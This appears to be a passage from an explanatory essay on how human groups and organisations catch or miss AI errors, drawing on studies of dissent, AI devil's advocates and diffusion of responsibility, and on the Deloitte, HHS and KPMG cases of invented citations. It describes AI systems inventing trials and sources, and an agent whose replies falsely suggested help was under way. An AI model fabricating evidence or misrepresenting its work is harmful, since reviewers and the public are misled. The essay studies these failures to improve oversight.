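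The difference comes from how each arrangement settles disagreements. People who received advice tended to keep their own answer. They kept a right answer 80% of the time when the AI contradicted it, but accepted the AI's correction of a wrong answer only 34% of the time. Tiebreakers in the tree sided with a correct AI 71% of the time and rejected a wrong one only 47% of the time. They had not seen the AI's answer, so it could not have persuaded them when they made the same mistake.

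The tree therefore uses more of an AI's right answers but is a poor defence against its wrong ones. The AI in these datasets was right 77% of the time. At that accuracy, the tree's advantage disappears if accepting a wrong answer does roughly three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A stronger tiebreaker helps. Disagreements arose in only 22% to 49% of cases, so an organisation could reserve its most experienced people for them.

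A tiebreaker can't help when the first person and the AI make the same mistake, because the procedure accepts their answer without asking anyone else. In the example above, shared errors make this happen in 14% of all cases instead of 6%. Where the AI gives a probability, its operators can reduce one kind of missed error by changing the threshold. A cancer-screening system that flags more scans as suspicious will raise more false alarms, but it will also disagree more often with a doctor who sees nothing wrong, and so send more of those scans to a second doctor.

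A chatbot's recommendation to a grant panel has no such threshold. Suppose, before seeing the briefing, Omar chooses the reading scheme because he once volunteered for a similar one. The AI recommends it because of the invented trial. The answers match, so the grant is approved under the procedure, and nobody compares the reasons or looks up the trial.

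## Whether dissent is voiced and heard

In a meeting, one member's doubt about an AI's answer changes the decision only if that member voices it and persuades the others to act on it. The hybrid confirmation tree does not require people to persuade one another.

### From a private doubt to a changed decision

Suppose Ruth chairs the grant panel and opens the meeting by saying that the trial in the AI's briefing convinced her. Omar agrees. Lena finds it odd that she has never heard of such a large trial. Her doubt will stop the panel from relying on the trial only if five things happen:

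1. Lena takes the doubt seriously instead of putting it down to her own ignorance.
2. She decides that raising it is worth the awkwardness.
3. She raises it before the panel moves on.
4. Ruth and Omar treat it as a reason to think again.
5. Somebody looks up the trial, or the panel stops counting it as evidence.

An AI that agrees with the majority makes most of these steps harder. Lena seems to have three sources against her: Ruth, Omar and the briefing. But Ruth and Omar took their view from the briefing, so there is only one. They can also answer her by citing authors and a sample size from the briefing, while she has only a feeling. A panel that agrees quickly also leaves her little time to speak.

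When the AI's briefing supports the view of Ruth, the chair, Lena can't question the briefing without also questioning Ruth. Ruth can answer a challenge by pointing to the evidence, so she doesn't need to use her authority. If she wrote the request for the briefing, she may have asked for the case in favour of the reading scheme, but the others see only that the briefing supports her view.

A group can correct fewer AI errors than one reviewer working alone if its members keep some doubts to themselves or fail to persuade each other. Suppose three independent reviewers each notice 60% of AI errors. Together they notice 94%. If they voice only half of their doubts, the group hears an objection to 66% of the errors. If each objection then has an even chance of persuading the others, the group corrects only 39%. One reviewer working alone would correct 60%, because they wouldn't have to convince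 anyone else.

### When several AI advisers agree

Lena could test her doubt privately by asking a few chatbots about the trial. If they all support the trial, she may never mention her doubt. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied how people respond to several AI advisers at once in *More Isn't Always Better*. Each of their 260 online participants made 50 predictions of one kind: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see a partner again. Participants answered, read the predictions of one, three or five AIs with short explanations written by GPT-4o, and answered again. Each AI was right 70% of the time, compared with about 64% for the participants' first answers.

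With three AI advisers instead of one, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% for income and from 64% to 68% for dating, but did not change significantly for reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any subject. People did not generally switch to the AIs' answer more often when there were more AIs, but they did when the AIs agreed.

| Three AI advisers | Kept a right first answer when most AIs were wrong: all agreed | Same, one AI dissented | Corrected a wrong first answer when most AIs were right: all agreed | Same, one AI dissented |
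|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

Harmful switching, from a right answer to a wrong one, fell from 58%–79% with a unanimous AI panel to 25%–40% when one AI dissented. But the dissenter also made people less willing to correct their own mistakes. With only two possible answers, an AI that broke with the majority always sided with a participant who had done the same, whether that participant was right or wrong. Participants who initially disagreed with the majority gave a correct final answer 53% to 57% of the time with a unanimous panel and 47% to 51% of the time with a split one.

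The effect of a single dissenter among five AIs was less certain. On the reoffending task, people who disagreed with the majority switched to its answer 67% of the time when all five agreed and 38% when one did not. The share who kept a correct first answer rose in two tasks and fell in the third, but none of these changes was statistically significant. When the AIs split three to two, participants became less confident and no more accurate.

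Tsuchiya and Baba did not control when the AIs agreed, so the cases that produced unanimous panels may differ in other ways from those that produced divided ones. Unanimous panels were also right more often, so following them was partly sensible. Participants reported little pressure from the AIs, averaging between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, though one wrote, "When the AI panels formed a majority, I felt I had to go along." In a follow-up with 88 more people, giving the advisers faces, names and a conversational tone made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance.

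The participants all worked alone, so the experiment covers only the start of Lena's path, where she decides whether to believe her own doubt.

### What an AI teammate does to the conversation

An AI that takes part in a meeting can also lead people to respond less to one another. In *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (2026; reviewed in Graffius, *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, 2026), Nia Nixon and colleagues compared 16 teams of two students and an AI with 17 teams of three students. Each team discussed a mountain-rescue dilemma by text for 18 minutes. The AI, a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, wrote more than anyone else and contributed the least new information. Students in its teams responded less to one another and reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status. They felt less valued the more the AI dominated the chat.

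Those are poor conditions for raising an objection, but the study didn't measure whether students held objections back or whether their decisions got worse. Graffius points out that the AI teams also had one fewer human. Each student had one human teammate to respond to instead of two, so some of the drop may be unrelated to AI. A quieter or better-informed AI might also have had a different effect.

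*Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (2026) compared teams of the same two kinds and found that word counts were more uneven in the teams with an AI. Humans' messages also drew slightly more follow-up than the AI's. The paper suggests that people may accept what an AI writes without much discussion, which would be worrying if the AI was wrong. But people could equally be ignoring it, and the counts don't show which is happening.

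### A junior member among seniors

In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tried to use AI to protect people who disagree with their superiors. They put 96 Korean participants into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", and told everyone that the seniors would decide whether the junior received a bonus. The groups chose a team leader and a contractor. Background instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one.

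Each group made one decision without AI and one with GPT-4o, which posted after every eight messages. In half of the groups, it wrote its own counterarguments to the majority. In the other half, the junior could also privately message GPT-4o, which reworded the message and posted it as its own opinion. The seniors didn't know about this relay, so they could not tell that the objection came from someone in the group.

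The relay made juniors feel worse. They gave these average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Juniors' ratings | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | With relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe to speak up | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Interviews help explain the result. Juniors expected their views to carry more weight when the AI expressed them, but the group ignored them. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors also had to follow the discussion while deciding what to send, and then wait for the AI's next turn. Some disliked how the AI reworded their messages.

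Lee and colleagues conclude that the relay increased juniors' participation, but the evidence is weak. Juniors typed more characters with the relay (709, compared with 578 without AI), but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and they did not send more messages.

The AI's own counterarguments made juniors more satisfied but did not make them feel measurably safer. An earlier paper, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, reports the same pattern in 12 groups. Its juniors' scores match those from the counterargument groups so closely that the two papers probably describe the same sessions, so they shouldn't count as separate findings. If the sessions are the same, the published averages imply that juniors in the relay groups rated their safety at about 4.8 without AI and 3.2 with it, a larger fall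 than the table shows.

Only 12 juniors used each version. The final decision matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time, but neither task had a right answer, so the experiment can't show whether groups lost good objections. The AI always opposed the seniors. An AI that supported them could leave a junior more isolated, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Four devil's advocates

A group can appoint a devil's advocate, a person or program assigned to argue against the prevailing view, instead of waiting for a member to object. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested whether a language model could play this role in groups that already had AI advice. The study was a sequel to the COMPAS experiment and used the same kind of task. Its 350 participants worked in 120 groups, which started with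 three members each, and predicted whether eight defendants would reoffend.

The researchers gave the advising AI, RiskComp, a blind spot by excluding Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier offences from its training data. On the study's cases, it was right 37.5% of the time about these defendants and 62.5% of the time about others. Participants saw no cases from the blind spot during practice.

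For each defendant, group members made a private prediction, saw RiskComp's prediction and discussed the case. Each member then gave a final answer, and the majority answer became the group's decision. Some groups also had a critic based on GPT-3.5. It opposed either RiskComp's prediction or the group's initial majority, and it was either static or interactive, which made four versions. A static critic posted three short challenges at the start and nothing after that. An interactive critic checked every message and questioned the reasoning of any member who argued for the position it opposed.

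| Critic | Groups | Main difference from the 24 groups with no critic |
|---|---|---|
| Static, against the AI | 28 | Followed right advice somewhat more (p = 0.06) |
| Interactive, against the AI | 28 | More accurate (p = 0.047) |
| Static, against the majority | 23 | None detected |
| Interactive, against the majority | 17 | None detected |

Chiang and colleagues describe the improvement with the interactive critic as more appropriate reliance on AI. The improvement was 0.135 standard deviations, probably no more than about seven percentage points. The researchers tested four critics on three outcomes, and one barely significant result among 12 comparisons could easily be due to chance.

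None of the critics significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong advice. The interactive critic helped mostly in ordinary cases, not in the blind spot, where RiskComp was usually wrong. One static critic generated the right question, "Is the RiskComp model biased against Black defendants?", but the group had no way to find out how the researchers had trained RiskComp, so it could do little with the question.

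Groups with the interactive critic that opposed the AI were the most accurate, but their members rated their own performance lowest. They also wrote about 200 more words than members with no critic and found their teammates' information less useful (3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4). Chiang and colleagues suspect that the constant argument made members uncomfortable. A panel that chose its tools by asking members which they liked might therefore reject one that made its decisions more accurate.

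Participants thought interactive critics were better and more collaborative than static ones. The interactive critics sometimes corrected a misreading of the file, such as by pointing out that a defendant was 21, not a juvenile. They could also repeat themselves or ask about facts that nobody had, and one group decided to ignore its critic.

### When the critic is wrong

A critic that always opposes the AI is wrong whenever the AI is right. In the cases Chiang and colleagues used, RiskComp was right 56% of the time on average, so the critics that opposed it argued for the wrong answer more often than the right one. If an AI were right 90% of the time, such a critic would be wrong 90% of the time.

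Whether this does harm depends on how much less persuasive the critic is when it is wrong. The AI advisers that Jones and colleagues tested won 81% of disagreements when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. Suppose a group always starts with its AI adviser's answer, and a critic with those success rates argues for the other option. If the adviser is right in a share a of cases, the critic improves the group's accuracy only if:

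0.81(1 − a) > 0.71a

The critic would correct more decisions than it overturns wrongly only if the adviser is right less than about 53% of the time. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, then in every 100 decisions the critic would correct about 8 wrong ones and overturn about 64 right ones. Real critics would do less damage because they ask questions and don't try to win every argument, and a group may resist persuasion better than one person would. But the more accurate the adviser, the better a critic must be at persuading people only when it has a good point.

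In the devil's advocate experiment, the critics that opposed RiskComp did not significantly reduce how often groups followed its correct advice, which is somewhat reassuring. The static critic may have made them follow it more often. Perhaps members became more confident in a correct answer after dealing with a weak objection. However, GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a newer one that argued more convincingly could lead groups to reject more wrong advice but also more correct advice.

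A critic can also hallucinate. Suppose the panel rightly prefers the breakfast club, and a critic invents a trial in Leeds which found that breakfast clubs lowered attendance. The remedy has then introduced a new persuasive error. Lena would have two fluent texts that disagree, which might at least prompt her to check their claims. A critic that only asks questions has fewer chances to invent evidence, but a question such as "Have you considered the attendance problem?" can still plant a false idea.

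Developers could make a critic more selective. The GPT-5 facilitator tested by Córdova and colleagues played devil's advocate only when a separate GPT-5 prompt rated the usefulness of doing so above 70 out of 100 and higher than that of a summary or a nudge. The rating was higher when members agreed quickly without exploring other options. Most participants received at least one such challenge. Groups with the facilitator still sent about 60% more messages agreeing on a choice than unaided groups, so the challenges don't seem to have kept them from agreeing.

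The facilitator also wrote summaries and nudges, so the experiment can't show how much the challenges contributed. Quick agreement is an imperfect warning sign, because groups agree quickly when the answer is obvious and when everyone has made the same mistake. A critic that reacts to speed will challenge the group in either case.

### Real and assigned dissent

Research on human groups also suggests that a devil's advocate helps less than a colleague who actually disagrees. In experiments published in 2001 by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, groups with a member who really held a minority view produced more and better solutions than groups with a member playing devil's advocate. The researchers also found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more support for the view they already held.

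The difference is partly due to how well people argue. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people assigned to object made superficial or unpersuasive arguments because they didn't believe them. The role can also threaten a person's sense of belonging in the group. Chiang and colleagues hoped that a language model would avoid both problems, since it can argue for either side and has no place in the group to lose. But when their AI critics failed to change the minds of majorities, they suggested that the model, like people assigned to object, might have been less persuasive than a real dissenter.

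A real objection is also better evidence of an error than an automatic one. Suppose 10 of every 100 claims in the charity's briefings are false, and Lena objects to 60% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. She will raise 15 objections, 6 of them to false claims, so a claim she questions has a 40% chance of being false. A critic that has to object to everything will question all 100, so a claim it questions has only a 10% chance of being false. Ruth and Omar would be right to pay more attention when Lena objects, even if the critic used the same words. They can learn something from an automatic objection only by examining its content.

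The relay that Lee and colleagues built therefore had a drawback beyond its effect on juniors' feelings. It made real disagreement look automatic. Seniors who ignored the AI's messages as routine opposition could not know that some came from a colleague who meant them. The relay protected juniors by hiding their names, but it also hid that any person disagreed, which removed one of the best reasons to listen.

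Who raises an objection matters less when others can check it. If an AI critic reported that the trial's supposed lead author is a marine biologist, Ruth could look up the name as easily as if Lena had said it.

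## Whether anyone checks the output

Any member of the grant panel could look up the trial's supposed lead author in a few minutes. But each of them may leave it to the others, or assume that the charity's staff checked the briefing. Organisations often treat the number of people who see a document as a safeguard. A consultant drafts it, a manager reviews it and a client approves it. These steps protect against an invented source only if at least one of these people looks for the source.

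### How a second reviewer can mean less checking

People feel less obliged to act when others could act instead, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In John Darley and Bibb Latané's classic 1968 experiment, students sat in separate rooms, talked over an intercom, and heard a recording of someone who seemed to be having a seizure. Of the students who thought only they could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

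Like reviewers who each receive a document by email, the students couldn't see what the others were doing. If five real bystanders had each independently had a 31% chance of going for help, at least one would have gone 84% of the time. That is almost exactly the figure for one person alone, so the four extra people would not have made help more likely.

A reviewer can have sensible reasons to check less when someone else is also checking. Suppose it takes Ruth ten minutes to look up a citation, one citation in 20 is false, and each false one that gets through will take her four hours to correct. If she is the only reviewer, looking up a citation saves her 12 minutes on average, so it is worth doing. Then Omar becomes the second reviewer, and Ruth expects him to catch half of the false citations. Her check now saves her only six minutes on average, so she skips it. Omar reasons the same way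 about Ruth, and nobody looks up the citation.

Reviewers may check less without stopping altogether. If Ruth alone would look up 80% of the citations, but she and Omar each look up a random half, they cover 75% between them. They do more work in total than Ruth would alone and miss more. Adding Omar helps only if each of them still looks up more than about 55%.

Invented citations can get past several academic peer reviewers. Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, found more than 100 invented citations in at least 53 accepted papers. Three or more reviewers had assessed each paper. This doesn't establish that the reviewers relied on one another, because they may never have thought checking references was their job. The count covers only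 accepted papers, so it can't show how many invented citations reviewers caught.

### Three published documents

In each of the following cases, a large organisation published false citations under its own name and outsiders found them. The public accounts don't describe what happened during internal review, so they can't establish that responsibility was diffused.

In May 2025, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a 526-page report on health staffing that the consulting firm Deloitte had written for it. That November, a local news outlet, the *Independent*, found that the report cited papers that did not exist, used made-up research in its cost-effectiveness analyses, and credited real researchers with work they had not done (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). One false citation listed Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing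 professor, with six co-authors, only three of whom she had ever worked with.

Deloitte told *Fortune* that AI did not write the report but "was selectively used to support a small number of research citations", without identifying them. It promised corrections and stood by its recommendations, but it is hard to assess whether they still hold without knowing which of them depended on the false papers. The province had paid nearly $1.6 million in eight instalments, but Paoli names nobody at Deloitte or in the government who reviewed the references.

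Deloitte had to refund part of its fee for a $290,000 report to the Australian government after a researcher noticed that it cited non-existent papers and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte acknowledged using a generative AI system from Microsoft for the report.

The US case began in June 2026, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published two notices inviting bids for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. The notices required applicants to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works, and cited seven articles on the subject. Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the counties and non-profits that sued HHS, looked up all seven. Two appeared to be completely made up. Three others had not appeared in the journals HHS named, though other journals had published articles with similar titles.

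Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) adds that the real articles HHS may have meant did not support its claims either. HHS cited one of them on adolescents' sexual decisions, but it was about infection rates among adults with multiple partners.

In August, Judge Christopher Cooper called such errors "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" in *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), an opinion of the US District Court for the District of Columbia. He was inferring from the type of error and made no finding that anyone at HHS had used AI. The passage on the citations doesn't identify who wrote or approved them.

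Cooper blocked the new policy until a final ruling. The citations were a small part of the reasoning, which also covered vague terms, the weak evidence for teaching only abstinence, and HHS's failure to explain why it had changed its policy. This decision did not restore existing grants. HHS had cancelled 53 of 67, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026).

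KPMG, another consulting firm, published a report in October 2025 on how companies around the world were using AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The following June, GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* reported that only five of the KPMG report's 45 citations accurately identified a real source. Another 28 gave a wrong title, author or date for a real source, and 12 were too vague to trace.

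Some of the examples in the report were also wrong. KPMG said that a Japanese railway company used AI agents, but the 2019 press release it cited doesn't mention AI. The agents mentioned in another source were people. Transport for London, the bank UBS, Swiss Federal Railways and Britain's National Health Service each told the *Financial Times* that KPMG had misdescribed how they used AI, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*.

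KPMG withdrew the report and began an investigation. The public evidence that KPMG used AI to write the report is indirect, although The Next Web states it as fact. GPTZero inferred AI use from the pattern of errors and from its own detection software, which it has a commercial interest in promoting. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) describes the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

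KPMG also said it expected all its people to validate content and verify sources when they used AI. A general expectation like this doesn't establish who should check which citation. The firm had issued several national versions of the report, largely identical apart from the foreword and contact details, so several offices may have had a chance to notice the errors, but no public information shows whether any of them checked.

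The people and organisations that exposed these errors had reasons to look for them that an internal reviewer may not have had. They were journalists, an opposing lawyer in a lawsuit, a company with a product to sell and organisations that knew the claims about themselves were false. Errors that internal reviewers catch before publication seldom become news, so although these cases show that review can fail, they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

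### Experiments on neglected checking

In *When humans stop thinking* (2026), Le and Kunz tested whether people check AI output less when they don't expect to be held accountable for it. They ran six role-play experiments with 1,370 participants. In one, 200 people played employees of a marketing agency who had to accept or reject four AI-written posts for a clothing shop. Two of the posts contradicted the facts about the shop, one by claiming that it was open 24 hours a day and the other by claiming that it shipped every order free.

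The researchers told some participants to check the posts thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. They told others that basic checking was enough and that no manager would review the posts. Participants also rated how accountable they felt, and the researchers measured what they call AI complacency, a tendency to deliberately skip checking AI output.

People who felt less accountable were more complacent, and complacent people accepted more of the false posts. Each extra point on the complacency scale was associated with 75% higher odds of accepting one false post and 60% higher odds of accepting the other. Complacency was not significantly associated with accepting the accurate posts. An experiment with 160 retail workers found a similar pattern. Workers with more years in the job were not significantly less complacent or better at rejecting the false output.

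These results are weaker evidence for assigning responsibility than they seem, because the main analysis uses participants' ratings of how accountable they felt instead of directly comparing the two sets of instructions. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more carefully, whatever a manager tells them.

Le and Kunz argue that people skip checks when they don't expect to have to justify their decisions. They also found that this mattered most when a task was complicated and competed with other urgent work, as often happens when someone reviews a long report before a deadline. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* summarises their paper less specifically, as finding that workers neglected checks mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

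In one of the six experiments, 250 participants played coordinators at a clinic where an AI system had drawn up a schedule that left out a break the doctor had asked for. Some imagined that their work depended on a team, and others that they worked independently. Among those who imagined a team, more complacent people were less willing to check the AI's output. Complacency made no significant difference among those who imagined working independently.

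Le and Kunz explain this by diffusion of responsibility, but their experiment is a poor test of that explanation. The team was imaginary, and at an average level of complacency, people who imagined one were about as willing to check as people who didn't. The researchers also told participants in the team version that mistakes could disrupt everyone's work, and told the others that mistakes would do little harm. That should have made people in the team version more careful, so it may have hidden some of the effect. The students in Nizamani's study worked in real teams and reported running fewer tests on AI output in team assignments, but the assignments also differed in other ways.

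### When an AI seems to be handling it

People may also leave a job to the AI itself. For *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people at a large technology company whose teams had added an AI agent to their group chats and shared documents. The agent answered questions, filed bug reports and joined conversations uninvited.

One person described a "bystander effect" in which colleagues had stopped replying to requests for help in the chat because the agent's response made it look as though somebody was dealing with the problem. The agent was no help at all. Another said the agent's emoji reactions caused confusion because colleagues used the same reactions to show that they had seen a message or taken care of it.

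The bystander effect is one person's account, and it concerns requests for help rather than checking documents, but something similar could happen in a review. If an AI system has left comments throughout a draft, the next reader may conclude that someone has checked the sources. Researchers could test this by giving reviewers a draft containing false citations, with or without AI comments about its style, and counting how many citations they look up.

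### Naming a checker

Making one person responsible for checking the AI's output is the obvious remedy for diffusion of responsibility. A group that shares credit for its decisions with an AI, as the COMPAS groups did, still needs a person who is accountable for the facts.

Some of the best evidence comes from studies of older automation. Skitka, whose two-person crews followed as many wrong instructions as people flying alone, also reported an experiment with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 2000. People using an automated aid in a flight simulator made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But they could check the aid against reliable instruments, which is easier than tracing an obscure citation.

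Dividing up the work also makes better use of time. Suppose a report has 60 citations, and Ruth, Omar and Lena each have time to look up 20. They will cover about 42 different citations if each picks 20 at random, and all 60 if they split the list. But splitting the list gives each citation only one reader, so nobody will catch a checker's mistake.

It is less clear what checkers should be held accountable for. In another experiment by Le and Kunz, 241 people played the role of customer service staff and considered an AI-written letter that wrongly blamed a television fault on the customer's power supply. More complacent people were more inclined to use the letter when the company was going to judge them on following its procedures, but complacency made no significant difference when it was going to judge them on results. This suggests that holding checkers accountable for following procedures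 may not be enough.

But among people with average complacency, those whom the company would judge on results were no less inclined to use the letter. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates also reported in 1996 that people made better judgements when they had to justify how they reached them than when they only had to answer for the outcome. An organisation could combine the two by asking the checker to copy out the sentence in each source that supports the claim, a procedure that is hard to complete honestly without opening the source.

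### Opening every cited source

Talmor found the problems in the HHS notices by looking up seven articles, so looking up sources works for catching invented ones. But the KPMG report shows that confirming a source exists isn't enough. GPTZero compared 33 of the report's sources with the claims they were supposed to support. The table shows the counts of GPTZero's published verdicts.

| | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Doesn't support it |
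|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate citation (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Real source, wrong details (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim, though one of the other four may have been placed two paragraphs too late. Of the 28 citations with wrong details, 11 led to sources that did support the claim. A reviewer who checked only for correct titles would have approved several unsupported claims and questioned 11 supported ones. The numbers are small and reflect one company's judgement, but they are a reason to read each source as well as find it.

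Even a thorough check of the footnotes will miss false claims that have none. KPMG's report also stated that a chatbot used by the airline Emirates could change passengers' flights, which GPTZero says is untrue. Reading the cited sources also won't reveal important studies that the writer left out.

No experiment seems to have measured how many AI errors a committee catches when it has to open every source. The closest evidence comes from studies of individuals. Kim's participants relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with links, and the law students who reviewed default judgments caught most of their assistant's mistakes when they could look up the lines it quoted.

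### Recording which passages came from AI

A language model continues text with whatever is likely, so it can cite sources that don't exist. A checker would therefore benefit from knowing which citations came from a model. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a federal case in Minnesota, the state attorney general's office submitted written evidence from Jeff Hancock, a professor at Stanford University. Hancock later admitted that it cited two non-existent articles, which GPT-4o had generated when he used it for drafting. The office said it had not known that the evidence included AI-generated citations.

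The judge threw out the evidence in January 2025 and, according to Legal AI Governance's *Kohls v. Ellison*, held that lawyers may now have to ask expert witnesses whether they used AI. A record kept during drafting would have answered that question before anyone filed the document, and would have settled what Judge Cooper and GPTZero could only infer from the style of the errors.

Evidence that such records reduce mistakes is lacking. Qadri and colleagues recommend that workplace software mark an agent's actions visibly and make them easy to undo, but they have not tested either change. Marking could also make reviewers less careful with unmarked passages, even though a writer can paste an invented citation into a paragraph written by hand. And if AI drafts nearly the whole document, nearly all of it is marked, and the marks no longer help a checker decide where to start.

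A more useful record would list the source of each important fact and who last looked at that source. This would also cover errors made by people, and it would stay informative however much of the text AI wrote. It depends on honest entries, but even a false entry would show afterwards who had claimed to check.

### When checking costs more than the AI saves

Axios points out that double-checking AI output can use up the hours the AI saved, but gives no figures. Suppose an AI system saves a charity three hours on a briefing with 40 citations. Checking all of them at six minutes each would take four hours, leaving the charity an hour worse off than if its staff had written the briefing. Staff writing from the sources would have read most of them along the way.

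The charity could check only the eight citations its recommendation depends on. That takes 48 minutes and still leaves more than two hours of the time saved. It should then delete the other 32 or mark them as unchecked, because readers will otherwise assume that someone has checked them.

However, the amount of checking should depend more on the harm an error could do than on the time the AI saved. Even at half an hour each, the seven articles in the HHS notices would have taken three and a half hours to look up, for a programme that received $101 million from Congress that year. If a decision needs every source checked and the checking takes longer than the AI saved, it is better to write the document without AI than to skip the checks.

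Checking takes less work when the writer has prepared for it. GPTZero found KPMG's citations slow to trace because they lacked web addresses and often named no real author. An organisation could require a working link and a quotation for every citation, so that the person who adds a source is the one who has to trace it.

An automated checker would take even less effort, but people have to deal with its false alarms. The agent that Qadri and colleagues studied went through one team's documents and flagged differences between versions as mistakes. One participant said its comments "stole time away from a lot of developers that morning".
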